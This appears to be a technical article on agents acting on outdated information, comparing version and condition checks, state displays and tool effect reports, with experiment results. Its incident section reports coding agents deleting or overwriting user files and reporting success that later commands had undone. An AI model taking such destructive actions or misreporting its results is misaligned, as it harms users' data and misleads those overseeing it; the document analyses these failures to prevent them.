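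That condition ensures that the passage hasn't changed, but the agent's reasons for editing it may still be outdated. Suppose the agent wants to add a fee to a line that passes an account and an amount to a payment function. Further up the file, a programmer has just swapped the order in which the function expects them. The line hasn't changed, so the edit succeeds, but the new line has the values in the wrong order. After the edit, the tool reports that the file contains other changes. The agent can then reread the file before later edits that depend on the surrounding text, but the report comes too late to prevent this error.

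Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models must always read a file before editing it, whereas newer models can edit an unread file if reading it would not require permission. Anthropic applies much the same rule to the Write tool, which replaces a whole file. Write takes no old text to match against the file, and the documentation lists no other comparison with the file's current content. A newer model can therefore overwrite a file it has never read, though it cannot overwrite an unread notebook or a file it has read only in part.

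Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has a similar pair of tools. According to Google's *File system tools reference*, the editing tool by default expects the old text to occur exactly once, while the tool that writes whole files overwrites any existing contents once the user approves. Approval is a weak substitute for a version check, because a user who likes the new text may not know that a colleague has changed the old text.

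### A snapshot, checked two ways

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares version checks with condition checks on operations an agent might carry out in a company's computer systems. One example is promoting a snapshot, which means making a saved copy of some data the copy in use. The agent reads that the snapshot has passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet and that company policy allows promotion. The record is at version 17.

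In simplified form, a write with a version check is:

```
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 'S' AND version = 17
```

A write with a condition check lists the facts that make the promotion safe:

```
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 'S' AND validation = 'PASSED' AND promoted = false
  AND policy = 'ALLOWED' AND integrity = 'OK'
```

Now suppose that something changes before the write arrives.

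| Change | Version | Still safe? | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | 18 | No | Refuses | Refuses |
| An audit updates a counter in the record | 18 | Yes | **Refuses** | Allows |
| Another program writes a note elsewhere | 17 | Yes | Allows | Allows |

Both checks stop the dangerous promotion. They differ on the audit, which changes the record but none of the facts that matter.

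In the notation from the first section, a condition check tests whether the proposition P is true at t₁, the moment of the commit. A version check tests whether the record is the same at t₁ as it was at t₀, when the agent read it. If the record is the same and P depends only on that record, then P has the same truth value at both times. This helps only if P was true at t₀. If an agent misreads "FAILED" as "PASSED" and the record doesn't change, the promotion will pass a version check, but a condition check will block it.

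A condition can also let an action proceed after a harmless change to a fact that does matter. In the insurance example, after the limit drops to 850, a version check would refuse the payment of 800, but a check that the limit is at least 800 would allow it.

Another proposal, the IETF's *Semantic Validators for HTTP*, would let a web server issue tags for a record's meaning instead of its exact form. This would avoid refusals when only the form differs, but a tag still shows only whether something has changed, so the drop to 850 could still block the approval.

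### Sixteen operations under each kind of check

Zheng and colleagues tested 16 operations on jobs, data pipelines, storage and access rights. These included promoting a snapshot, restarting a failed job, deleting a file that nothing refers to and disabling a former employee's account. For each operation, the researchers paired changes that made the action unsafe with similar changes that left it safe.

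The tests ran the operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. A script always requested the correct action, and a second program made its change at the worst possible moment, inside any gap the method left. Each method went through 3,520 trials, of which 1,600 had a dangerous change, 1,600 a harmless one and 320 no change. A separate checker scored the results from the database's log and final state.

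| Method | Unsafe writes, all trials | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write with no check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Refuse if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version check | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition check | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock the record, check, then write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

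Checking first and then writing in a separate step was no better than not checking, because the second program always made its change just after the check. The 45.5% is the share of trials with a dangerous change, none of which was caught.

The 80% rate of needless refusals for version checks also follows from the study's design. A version check refuses whenever the record has changed, and the researchers put 80% of the harmless changes in the record. In a real system, the rate depends on how often people edit records for unrelated reasons.

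The checker counted a trial as a safe completion if the final state was right, even when the other program had brought it about, for instance by promoting the snapshot first. This happened in 700 of the dangerous trials under the version check and 700 under the condition check. Leaving those out, the agent's own write succeeded safely in 54.5% of trials with the condition check and 18.2% with the version check, so the condition check let three times as many safe actions through.

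The lock scored highest because it made the other program wait until the agent had finished, so the action was still safe when it ran. But that isn't always the better outcome. If the snapshot fails validation just after promotion, the company is left using bad data, even though the write broke no rule.

In another test, 16 programs each made about 20 changes a second at random times, while agents paused for 0.3 seconds before writing. When one change in ten was harmless, writes with no check were unsafe in 66.0% of attempts, and the version check needlessly refused 4.8% of attempts. When seven in ten were harmless, the version check needlessly refused 45.5% of attempts and completed 33.5% safely, while the condition check completed 77.8% safely.

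In these runs, a separate check just before the write led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. This is much safer than in the worst case, as long as nobody times changes to fall between the check and the write. But there is little reason to use a separate check where the outside system accepts conditional writes, which were also faster. The condition check took a median of 0.19 milliseconds and the version check 0.10, compared with 0.30 for the separate check, which needs two requests.

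### Why the harness should hold the version number

A scripted request always contains the right version number, but a model may not copy it correctly. To test this, Zheng and colleagues collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B. For each proposal, they asked for an action, the record it applied to and the version the model expected to find. They then replayed the same proposals under every method, so differences in the results came from the checks, not the models.

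When the database compared the record with the version number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of the decisions ended in an unsafe write. None did when it used the version number that the harness had recorded when the record was read.

Phi-4-mini made nearly all of the errors. In 43.7% of its proposals, it wrote a different version number from the one it had been shown, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. Suppose it reads version 17 but writes 18. If the snapshot then fails validation, the record moves to version 18, the numbers match, and the promotion goes through despite the failed validation. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-3B, made the same kind of mistake, which led to unsafe writes in 14.8% of decisions in one set of proposals and 31.7% in another. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number almost perfectly, and at most 1.1% of their decisions led to unsafe writes.

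A larger model would probably copy the tag reliably, but it doesn't need to, because the harness can store the tag when a lookup returns and attach it to the next write without showing it to the model. The harness should store the tag from the reading that entered the model's context. If it later refreshes the record for another purpose and keeps the newer tag, the check will pass even though the model planned its action from the older text.

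A larger model doesn't remove the need for the check either. In the researchers' simulator, the models that never declined to act made unsafe writes in 41.7% of cases when nothing guarded the write. The rate was the same for Gemma4-31B and the much smaller Qwen3-4B because neither could observe changes made after it read the state. The models' stated confidence barely distinguished safe actions from unsafe ones.

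### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The condition check's perfect score applies only to the conditions the researchers gave it. They also tested five dangers that those conditions didn't cover, with 20 trials of each, and the check didn't block the action in any trial.

| Action | What changed | Where | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote a snapshot | A newer snapshot had already gone live | Same record | Refuses | Allows |
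| Grant access | The approval had expired | Same record | Refuses | Allows |
| Replace a stolen password or key | Another replacement was under way | Same record | Refuses | Allows |
| Delete an unused file | Another job had started using it | Another table | Allows | Allows |
| Add workers to a job | The shared quota had run out | Another table | Allows | Allows |

This can happen with the access grant, whose condition requires the approval field to contain "APPROVED". When the approval expires, the system records the expiry in a separate field and leaves "APPROVED" in place. Every fact on the list is still true, so the condition check passes. The version check rejects the grant because the record has changed, even though it has no rule about expiry.

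A version check therefore gives some protection against dangers that nobody anticipated, but it also refuses many safe actions. It can detect only changes to the record. The last two changes did not affect the record or its version number, so neither kind of check could detect them.

Leaving out a condition the builder knows about has much the same effect. When Zheng and colleagues removed the policy condition, every withdrawal of permission between the read and the write went undetected. Testing the condition against a stored copy of the policy was just as bad, because the copy was out of date. Removing the integrity condition made no difference, because another condition happened to catch the same cases. A builder can run the same kind of test by deleting one condition at a time and checking whether something goes wrong.

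The researchers tried two repairs for the file that another job had started using. The first allowed the deletion only if the other table contained no reference to the file. This worked if the other job had finished recording its reference before the deletion began. It failed in all 100 trials where the recording and the deletion overlapped, because the deletion could use a view of the database from before the reference was complete.

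The second repair made both programs lock the file's record first. The deletion had to wait for the other job to finish, and it looked for references only after getting the lock. With this repair, no unsafe deletions occurred in either situation, and the median time rose only from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds. But the repair works only if the other program takes the same lock, which a builder who controls only the agent can't arrange alone.

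A lock in one database also cannot protect a fact held in another. In one version of the experiment, the program checked permission with a separate service and then wrote to the database without checking again. Whenever permission was withdrawn between the two steps, the write still went through, which made 9.1% of all writes unsafe. The researchers suggest having the permission service issue a token that the database verifies as part of the write.

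### What a refusal should tell the agent

When a server refuses a request with a 412 error, the correct response is to fetch the record again, rework the change from its current content and submit it with the new tag, according to http.dev, a reference site for web developers. If the agent resends the same request with the old tag, it will fail every time.

Fetching the new tag and resending the old change is worse, because it can succeed. If a harness responds to a rejected promotion by automatically updating the version from 17 to 18 and trying again, the version check passes and the invalid snapshot goes live. A condition check would reject the second attempt too, because the validation has still failed.

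Zheng and colleagues tested whether the wording of a refusal affects what the agent does. They used 1,839 refusals from four models. All the refusals followed dangerous changes, so retrying the action was never safe. Each model received four different messages about the same situations.

| What the agent received | All four models: unsafe retries | Llama-3.2-3B | Other three, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
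| Notice that the version had changed, with a reading from a copy of the database that could be out of date | 48.2% | 96.5% | 31% |
| The same notice, with the true current state | 26.6% | 86.7% | 5% |
| Notice that a required condition had failed, with the true current state | 5.2% | 13.3% | 2% |
| The particular condition that had failed, with its current value | 1.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |

Three of the models improved mainly because they were given the true current state. A reading from an outdated copy may still list the snapshot as valid, which gives an agent that trusts it good reason to retry. Llama-3.2-3B, however, retried in most cases even when given the true state, and largely stopped only when the notice described the problem as a failed condition. The pooled figures therefore make the notice's wording look more important than it was for most of the models.

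Naming the particular condition reduced unsafe retries by a further 3.6 percentage points. This was below the five points the researchers had set in advance as the smallest difference that mattered, but including the information takes almost no effort. For the snapshot, the refusal could read "Not promoted: validation is now FAILED; this action requires PASSED."

The experiment has two limits that matter here. All four models were small and open-weight, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and they ran in compressed form with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The strongest current models may retry less often whatever the message contains. (The results for scripted writes don't have this problem, since the database applies the same test whichever model sent the request.)

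The study also measured only retries that were wrong. If an audit has changed the counter, an agent refused by a version check ought to check the record again and retry, and a message that discouraged this would leave a safe task unfinished. Builders using version checks should therefore return the current record and list the fields that have changed, so that the agent has the information to tell a safe retry from a wrong one.

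### Choosing a check

The choice depends mainly on where the relevant facts are kept and whether anybody can list them.

| Use | When |
|---|---|
| Version check | The facts are in the record being changed, nobody is sure of having listed them all, and a needless refusal costs only another lookup |
| Condition check | The facts are in that record, the builder can list them, and people often edit the record for other reasons |
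| Lock | The facts are spread over several records in one database, and every program that changes them will take the same lock |
| Human decision | Software cannot test the facts as part of the write, or judging them takes discretion, and a mistake would be hard to undo |

Many systems already support the first two. Zheng and colleagues list the web's If-Match header, resource versions in Kubernetes (which manages programs across many machines), and condition expressions in Amazon's DynamoDB database. For a new system, a version check held by the harness is the better default, because it needs no list of conditions and its errors are unnecessary refusals. If these refusals become a nuisance, the builder can use the log of them to see which changes were harmless and write conditions that allow for those changes.

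A builder can also combine the version check with the listed conditions. If the version is unchanged, the write goes ahead. If it has changed, the harness tests the conditions and gives the model the changed fields to review, and any new attempt carries the new version number. The model can then still catch dangerous changes to the record that the conditions don't cover, and an audit update adds one step instead of making the whole task fail.

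A lock should cover only the final check and the write. The agent should finish its reasoning before taking the lock, because holding it during reasoning blocks everyone else who needs the locked resource.

A person's approval can also be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. If a manager approves the access grant at 9:11 and the agent carries it out at 9:30, the record may have changed in between. The write should still include a version or condition check, based on the record the manager saw.

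A check inside the taxi firm's system cannot cover the clinic's record, but the agent can cancel a taxi free of charge, so a person hardly needs to approve the booking. The agent can book first, then look up the appointment again and cancel the taxi if the session has moved. Because this lookup comes after the booking, it will show the receptionist's 9:07 edit and any other move made before the booking, unless somebody has since moved the session back.

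## Showing the agent the current state

Since the taxi firm can't check the clinic's records at the commit, the taxi's destination depends on what the agent believes at 9:11. A builder can correct that belief with a state display, which is text or an image that shows the agent the current facts. Kadu and colleagues tested whether such a display prevents stale actions and whether a reminder to check would work as well.

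### An experiment that varies one page

The clinic tasks take place in a simulated workplace with a mailbox, a calendar and a booking portal. In one task, the agent has to book a patient into an influenza vaccination session at 15:00 on 20 August. It finds her email address in a message, checks her calendar for a clash, and reads a page that lists each session's location. Then it fills in a booking form, including the choice of clinic, and reaches a review page before submitting.

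The session moves when the agent opens the booking form, after the portal has already displayed the old location. This happens once in every run, and no message announces it. The list of sessions stays available, so the agent can always go back and look. Only the review page differs between the three versions of a task:

- In one version, the page contains nothing extra.
- In another, it names the session, reminds the agent to verify it, and links to the original record.
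- In the third, it has the same reminder and link, plus the session's current location.

Claude Opus 5 attempted the same 16 tasks in each version. A run counted as a success only if the agent made exactly one booking, at the right clinic, changed nothing else, finished the remaining steps and reported the result correctly.

| Review page | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| Reminder and link | 2 of 16 |
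| Reminder, link and current location | 15 of 16 |

The agent followed the link in only one of the 16 runs that offered it without displaying the location. In the 16 runs that displayed the location, the agent failed once, because it never submitted a booking, and it never booked the old clinic.

Thirteen tasks succeeded with the location displayed and failed with the reminder alone, and none did the reverse. If displaying the location made no difference, each of those 13 tasks would have been just as likely to have the opposite result. The chance of all 13 favoring the same condition would be 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 0.0002.

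### The insurance approvals

In one insurance task, the agent should approve the claim minus the deductible, up to the current limit. The claim was for 2,769.51 and the deductible was 75, which left 2,694.51. The limit was 1,550 when the agent first read the policy, but it rose to 3,050 before the approval, so the right amount was 2,694.51. An agent relying on the old limit would approve 1,550, and one that copied the new limit would approve 3,050.

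The display showed the current policy record, which included the limit but not the amount to approve, so the agent still had to calculate that amount. Three models attempted the same ten claims with and without the display.

| Model | Success without display | Success with display | Reopened the policy after the change, without display | Reopened it, with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
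| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Opus 5 looked up the policy again even without the display, so the display could not improve its score. The same model had failed all 16 clinic tasks when the review page contained nothing extra. The instructions may explain the difference, because the insurance instructions specified the limit "as it stands when you approve", whereas the clinic instructions only named the page that listed the locations. But Sonnet 5 received the same insurance instructions and looked again in only one of ten runs, so a builder can't rely on wording alone.

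With the display, Sonnet 5 approved the right amount in all ten runs, and its one failure was a badly formatted final report. Gemini approved an outdated amount in nine runs without the display and in none with it. It still failed five runs with the display because it used up its 40 actions before approving anything. Going back to correct the amount probably took the extra actions, since Gemini finished all three control runs in which only an unrelated policy had changed. The display therefore helped Gemini more than its score of 5 out of 10 suggests, because an unfinished approval is easier to fix than a wrong one that nobody can reverse.

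### How strong the evidence is

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the display made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Running more tests makes it more likely that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by luck, so Kadu and colleagues corrected their 12 tests with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next smallest by 11, and so on.

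The advantage of displaying the clinic's location over giving a reminder remains significant after the correction, with an adjusted p-value of 0.003, but Sonnet 5's improvement on the insurance claims does not. Its original p-value of 0.008 was the third smallest, so the method multiplied it by ten, to 0.078. However, the method counted 12 tests, including five planned comparisons that never produced a usable result. With only the seven completed tests, the adjusted p-value would have been 0.039. The researchers also chose the set of 12 after seeing the insurance results. The Sonnet result seems promising but unconfirmed.

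Gemini's result was not part of this set. Five claims improved and none got worse, which gives a p-value of 0.0625 even before correction. Sonnet 5 also started the clinic tasks, but it had completed only 21 of 51 planned runs when the experiment ended, too few to draw a conclusion.

All these results are also limited because each model attempted each task only once per version, and both workflows belong to the same synthetic workplace. The agents also had unusually little access to their own history. At each step, a new session of the model received the current page, a list of its past actions, and its own notes of up to 300 characters each, but none of the earlier pages. The old location remained only in those notes and in the half-completed form. Most agents keep the original reading in their context, which might help them notice a conflict with the display or might give the old value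 more weight. It isn't possible to tell which from these experiments.

The display also saved the agent from having to return to the list of sessions, which matters when it has only 48 actions. Running out of actions does not explain the clinic results, though, because the agent booked the old clinic in all 14 failed runs with the reminder. The agent may still have skipped the lookup to save effort. Showing the current location could also have helped by visibly contradicting the agent's draft, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

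A larger study had a similar result. According to Kadu and colleagues, Bojie Li and colleagues gave agents more to observe between steps, such as video frames, transcribed audio and narration, and success on 100 changing browser tasks rose by 17 to 48 percentage points.

### Correct information does not guarantee a correct action

An agent that has seen the right value may still act on the wrong one. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* splits the expected loss from an action into the loss that perfect knowledge of the state would remove and the belief-action gap, which is the extra loss from not choosing the action that is best given the agent's own beliefs.

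Suppose sending a taxi to the wrong clinic costs $50, and the agent believes there is an 80% chance that the session is at clinic A. If it sends the taxi to clinic A, its expected loss is $10, all from not knowing the state. If it sends the taxi to clinic B, its expected loss is $40, with $10 from not knowing the state and $30 from acting against its own belief.

A state display can remove the $10 loss but not necessarily the $30 loss. Little of the second kind of loss remained in the clinic experiment, since Opus 5 never booked the old clinic once it had seen the new location. The models that stated that an appointment had passed and then recommended preparing for it had the right information but didn't use it.

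### When a notice announces the change

A reminder to check contains no information about whether anything has changed. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a more informative message in *AGIBenchmark*. They gave 15 open-weight models 24 tasks, including booking trains, matching invoices and repairing code. Each task had one version in which all the initial information was correct and another in which one item, such as a budget or an expense limit, was out of date.

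The first time the agent used that information, the tool's reply included a notice of what had changed and where to read the current information. In the software tasks, the notice appeared only after the agent first edited a file. The final task was the same in both versions, and the researchers made sure that a solution based on the old information would fail.

| Model | Correct from the start | Corrected during the task |
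|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 22 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 17 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 17 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| All 15 models | 129 of 360 | 97 of 360 |

Of the 129 successes with correct information, 52 became failures when the information needed correcting. Twenty other cases went from failure to success. Each model attempted each version once, so some changes in both directions are luck, but luck alone would be unlikely to produce so many more losses than gains. Two finance tasks and one inquiry task accounted for 19 of the losses and none of the gains. The software tasks had more gains than losses, seven to one, and the results don't show why.

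The form of the notice may have made the tasks harder than necessary. In most of them, the reply with the notice also contained the old information, so the agent had to make another call to get the new version. Zhu and colleagues did not test a notice that included the new information. The clinic results suggest that including it would help, and doing so would be easy because software that can report a change can usually return the new value too.

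Even so, an announcement seems to work much better than a general reminder. In exploratory runs by Kadu and colleagues, Opus 5 completed 7 of 8 bookings when a pop-up announced that the session had moved. It reread the list of sessions before choosing a clinic in all seven successful runs, but not in the failed one. These runs used an earlier version of the experiment, so they are only roughly comparable with the 2 successes in 16. Still, it makes sense that an agent would look again when given a specific reason to.

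### Designing a state display

A website often has a review page where a display can go, but an agent that calls tools directly may go from decision to commit in one step. The builder can create a review step by splitting the booking tool in two. A "prepare" call sends the proposed booking to the harness, which reads the clinic's record and returns a state display. Only a later "confirm" call books the taxi. For the appointment that moved, the display might read:

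```
TAXI BOOKING: NOT YET SENT
Session now:  Thursday 10:00, clinic B  (clinic records, read 09:11:04)
Your draft:   taxi to clinic A          DOES NOT MATCH
Taxi system:  LIVE. Confirming sends a real car.
```

The evidence for the parts of this design is uneven.

| Design choice | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show the current value as well as a reminder | Tested | It raised success from 2 to 15 of 16 clinic tasks |
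| Show it at the point of decision | Partly tested | The successful displays were on the review page, but no experiment compared this with an earlier page |
| Put it beside the agent's draft | Partly tested | The review page contained both, but no experiment separated them |
| Name the source | Inferred from cockpit and ship research | Several of the Royal Majesty's displays repeated one receiver's estimate |
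| Give the time of reading | Inferred from cockpit and ship research | A position looks the same whether it is current or hours old |
| State the mode and what it means | Inferred from cockpit and ship research | Pilots missed mode indications, or saw them without working out their consequences |

The last three choices add only a few words, so a builder can adopt them without waiting for an experiment. The time of reading should not be the only addition, however, because most models made poor use of timestamps. Timestamps mainly help the harness, which can withhold readings that are too old, and the person who later reviews the log.

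The sample includes "Confirming sends a real car" because "LIVE" alone would leave the agent to work out what the mode means for this action. The earlier exploratory runs with the clinic displays suggest that the wording can otherwise be very plain. The review page in those runs had a small table with the session, date and current location, and no statement that anything had changed. Opus 5 still went from 0 to 10 successes in 10 tasks.

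With the same table, Sonnet 5 improved from 0 to 6 of 10 runs. The agent received the page as text and could also open a screenshot. It opened the screenshot of the review page in all six successes, but relied on the text alone in three of the four failures. Because Sonnet 5 chose whether to open the screenshot, the image may not have caused the improvement. The model may have just examined the page more carefully in those runs. A builder whose agent receives both text and images should test the display in both formats.

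The display should contain the facts the decision depends on and make clear what each one means. In the insurance tasks, a simple script that entered the displayed limit as the approved amount would have been right in seven of ten cases. Both Claude models handled the other three correctly, but a weaker model might copy the most prominent number. Labelling that number "policy limit" and showing the claim and deductible beside it makes that mistake less likely. If the rule is as simple as taking the smaller of two numbers, ordinary code can calculate the amount instead of the agent.

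### When the display is out of date

A state display can be out of date as soon as the harness creates it. In the insurance runs with the two Claude models, the limit typically changed about 76 seconds before the approval. A display refreshed every five minutes would have missed roughly three quarters of such changes. The harness should therefore read the facts when the agent asks to commit. It should read them from the system of record, because a display built from the agent's notes would make an outdated belief look newly confirmed.

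The display must show when each value was read. If the harness prints the current time above a value it fetched ten minutes ago, the agent can't tell that the value is old. If the clinic's system does not respond, the harness should show an error such as "Location unavailable since 09:04; last known: clinic A". The Royal Majesty's console looked the same before and after its satellite signal failed. An error message is less convenient than a familiar value, but it gives the agent a reason to wait or ask.

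Old displays cause another problem in agents that keep their full history. After ten displays, the context contains ten statements headed "current state", only one of which is the latest. Kadu and colleagues did not encounter this problem, because their agents never saw earlier pages. The harness could delete the old displays, but the provider may then be unable to reuse its earlier computation. A cheaper option is to leave them in place, timestamp each one, and state in the newest that it replaces all earlier ones. The model may not always follow that statement, so this approach needs testing over long conversations.

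A display that was correct at 9:11:04 can be out of date by 9:11:08, while the agent is still deciding whether to confirm. If the displayed facts are in the record that the agent is about to change, the harness should attach the version number it read for the display to the write. The version check will then reject the write if the record has changed since then.

### When the warning becomes routine

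Suppose one appointment in 1,000 has moved by the time an agent makes the booking. If every booking comes with the line "Please verify the location", the agent can't tell from that line whether an appointment has moved, and checking will turn up nothing new 999 times out of 1,000. People learn to ignore warnings like this. A language model may also treat a line it has seen many times as unimportant, and the agents that followed a standing instruction to check during their first job mostly failed to follow it during the next.

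A warning is more informative if it appears only when the draft and the current record disagree. The harness can compare them in ordinary code when both contain the same kind of fact, such as a clinic's name or an account number. It should compare only facts that affect the action, so an edited phone number doesn't trigger a warning about the taxi's destination. When the draft is free text and code can't compare it reliably, the harness can show the current value without a warning and leave the comparison to the model.

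Showing the value appears to be harmless when nothing relevant has changed. The agents completed all 12 control runs across the clinic and insurance tasks, in which an unrelated record changed and the review page displayed the relevant, unchanged one. Notices about unrelated changes may be riskier. In the exploratory runs, Sonnet 5 completed all four tasks when the notice was about its own session, but only two of four when it was about another session. Four tasks are too few to settle the question, but a builder has little reason to announce irrelevant changes.

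These experiments provide little evidence about whether agents keep paying attention to the display after seeing it many times. In the insurance runs, each agent saw the display once or twice before approving a claim and started the next task with no memory of the last. A builder could test for habituation by giving an agent a long series of ordinary bookings and then one in which the location has changed.

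### The cost in context

The sample display takes up perhaps 80 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. If the harness adds one at each of 100 steps and keeps them all, the displays occupy 8,000 tokens by the end. The model also receives the earlier ones again at every step, so the total it processes is

80 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 404,000 tokens.

Reusing earlier computation reduces processing, but the old displays still take up room in the context. If the agent commits only three actions during those 100 steps, a display before each one adds 240 tokens. For most facts, the display belongs just before the agent commits an action.

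A few facts, such as which folder or database the agent is working in, affect almost every action. The harness can add a message whenever one of these facts changes and repeat it before a risky action. Codex already announces changes to its working directory and permission settings this way, as Bolin describes, so turns without a change need no extra message. Claude Code, by contrast, reports other changes in a file only after an edit.

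Even when an agent sees its current screen at every step, the screen has to include the right facts. The clinic agents received the full, up-to-date text of the current page each time, but the booking form did not contain the session's location. Without the extra line on the review page, the agent could read everything it was shown correctly and still book the wrong clinic.

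## Making tools report what their actions did

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to rename the folder it was working in and move the files in it to a new folder. By the end of the session the original folder was empty, and neither he nor the agent could find the files. A state display shows an agent what is true before it acts, but this agent went wrong because it didn't know what its last command had done.

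### How the files disappeared

A news report in the AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) gives the order of events. The frontpage copy of a Hacker News discussion started by Gupta quotes some of the commands.

| Step | What the agent did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in | It decided to create a new folder and move the files there |
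| 2 | Ran `mkdir` to create "anuraag_xyz project" one level up | It continued as if the folder existed |
| 3 | Ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | The loose files left the project folder, but the subfolders stayed |
| 4 | Moved the subfolders separately | The project folder was empty |
| 5 | Tried to reverse the moves when Gupta asked | It found neither the new folder nor the files |

In Gupta's account, the `mkdir` command failed, so the new folder never existed. Windows then treated "anuraag_xyz project" as a new name for each file instead of a place to put it. Each file took that name and overwrote the one before, so only the last would have survived.

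The failed `mkdir` is plausible, but the overwriting is doubtful, and nobody has settled what happened to the files. Gupta wrote that he had almost no knowledge of Windows commands and that an AI had helped with the analysis. Microsoft's page on `move` doesn't describe the behaviour in his explanation, and according to the page, the command asks before overwriting a file unless it runs from a batch script. One commenter reported that `move` refuses to combine several files into one. In PowerShell, the newer Windows command line, Microsoft says the first file takes the missing folder's name, and the command then gives an error because a file with that name already exists. Another commenter noted that Gupta's explanation requires a surviving file called "anuraag_xyz project", and there is none in the log.

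The agent's explanation doesn't settle it either. The agent wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the moves as successful, but it had made no new observation that could confirm this. It also said that its security settings kept it from searching outside the project folder. If so, it had sent the files to a place it couldn't inspect. An agent that can write to a folder should also be able to list that folder's contents.

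A user's report on the forum of Cursor, another coding tool, describes the same kind of overwriting with better evidence. In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, the agent wrote a loop to rename about 883 photos. The loop used a feature of the bash command shell but ran in a different shell, zsh, so the part of each name that should have been unique came out empty. Every photo got the same name, and each rename overwrote the previous photo. One file of about 50 kilobytes remained.

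### Returning is not the same as working

Each agent assumed that a command had worked once it returned. A command-line program returns a number when it finishes, normally zero for success. The rename command normally replaces any file that already has the new name, so in the Cursor case every rename probably returned zero. That meant only that each command had run as written, and the user still lost 882 photos.

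Other tools report only that they have received a request. A taxi firm's server may reply "OK" as soon as it has put a request in a queue, before any program has changed the booking. An agent may then wrongly believe that the booking has changed. *When Tools Lie* (2026), a blog post, traces this mistake to a habit of treating a tool call like a function inside a program, which returns only when its work is done.

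A success message can also be accurate when it appears but outdated after a later command. *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files* is a user's account of a command run in Google's Antigravity coding tool. The command opened each file for writing before reading it, which emptied the file and left nothing to read. It damaged about 54 source files, reducing many to a single blank line. The agent had reported a successful build, but that build ran before the command, so it couldn't show whether the files were still intact afterwards. When the user tried "Undo", nothing visible happened and no error appeared.

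*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two errors of this kind. In a false transition, the agent believes that a command or page change succeeded when it didn't, which is the assumed effect described in the first section. The agent then tends to build on work that doesn't exist. In a missed transition, the agent fails to notice that the state changed, so it may do the same work twice.

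Their study collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A language model sorted the failures into seven overlapping categories. On a sample of 40 failed runs, its labels matched one person's with a kappa of 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The categories don't show how common false transitions are, because the paper puts two nearly identical examples in different categories. A shell command that fails for lack of permission appears under environment errors, while an invalid command that fails silently appears under accumulated errors.

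Even a low rate of unnoticed failures matters in a long task. If each action has a 1% chance of failing without the agent noticing, the chance of at least one such failure in 50 actions is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often models go wrong after an action fails. They saved everything an agent could read just before a decision, gave each snapshot to 13 models, and had another model judge the next action. Every snapshot contained enough evidence for a correct decision. In one set, the previous action had not had its expected effect, like the click that left Mike Chen's chat on the screen. The share of clearly unfaithful actions in this set ranged from 20.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 56.4% for two Llama models.

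In another set, where the feedback explicitly marked an earlier action as an error, 11 of the 13 models took unfaithful actions less often. The comparison is loose because the two sets contain different tasks, but it makes sense that an error message would be easier to act on than an unchanged page. The rates are a poor guide to ordinary use of current agents because Zhang and colleagues chose situations that tend to cause trouble, the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the judging model agreed with people only about three quarters of the time.

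A false report may be worse than no report. *ToolGate* (2026) had a model that works with images commit to an answer immediately before and after each tool call. In 309 cases, the model's answer before the call was right and the tool's output was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases (13.9%).

### Correct answers that hide a false belief

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines how agents recover from a bad tool result. The researchers took runs in which an agent had answered a question correctly, altered one tool result that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with accurate tools. They did this in 3,175 runs across three models and six kinds of alteration.

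Agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged. In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent answered correctly but never acknowledged that the earlier result was wrong. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant results but usually missed wrong ones that read smoothly. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the condition, while Llama 3.3 70B recovered in only 71% to 78%.

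An agent that recovers silently may have kept the false belief and reached the right answer by another route, dropped the belief without comment, or known the answer from its training. A grader who sees only the final answer can't tell these cases apart. Soni's *ToolFailBench* makes a related objection to single overall scores, which can hide whether an agent used the evidence that a tool returned.

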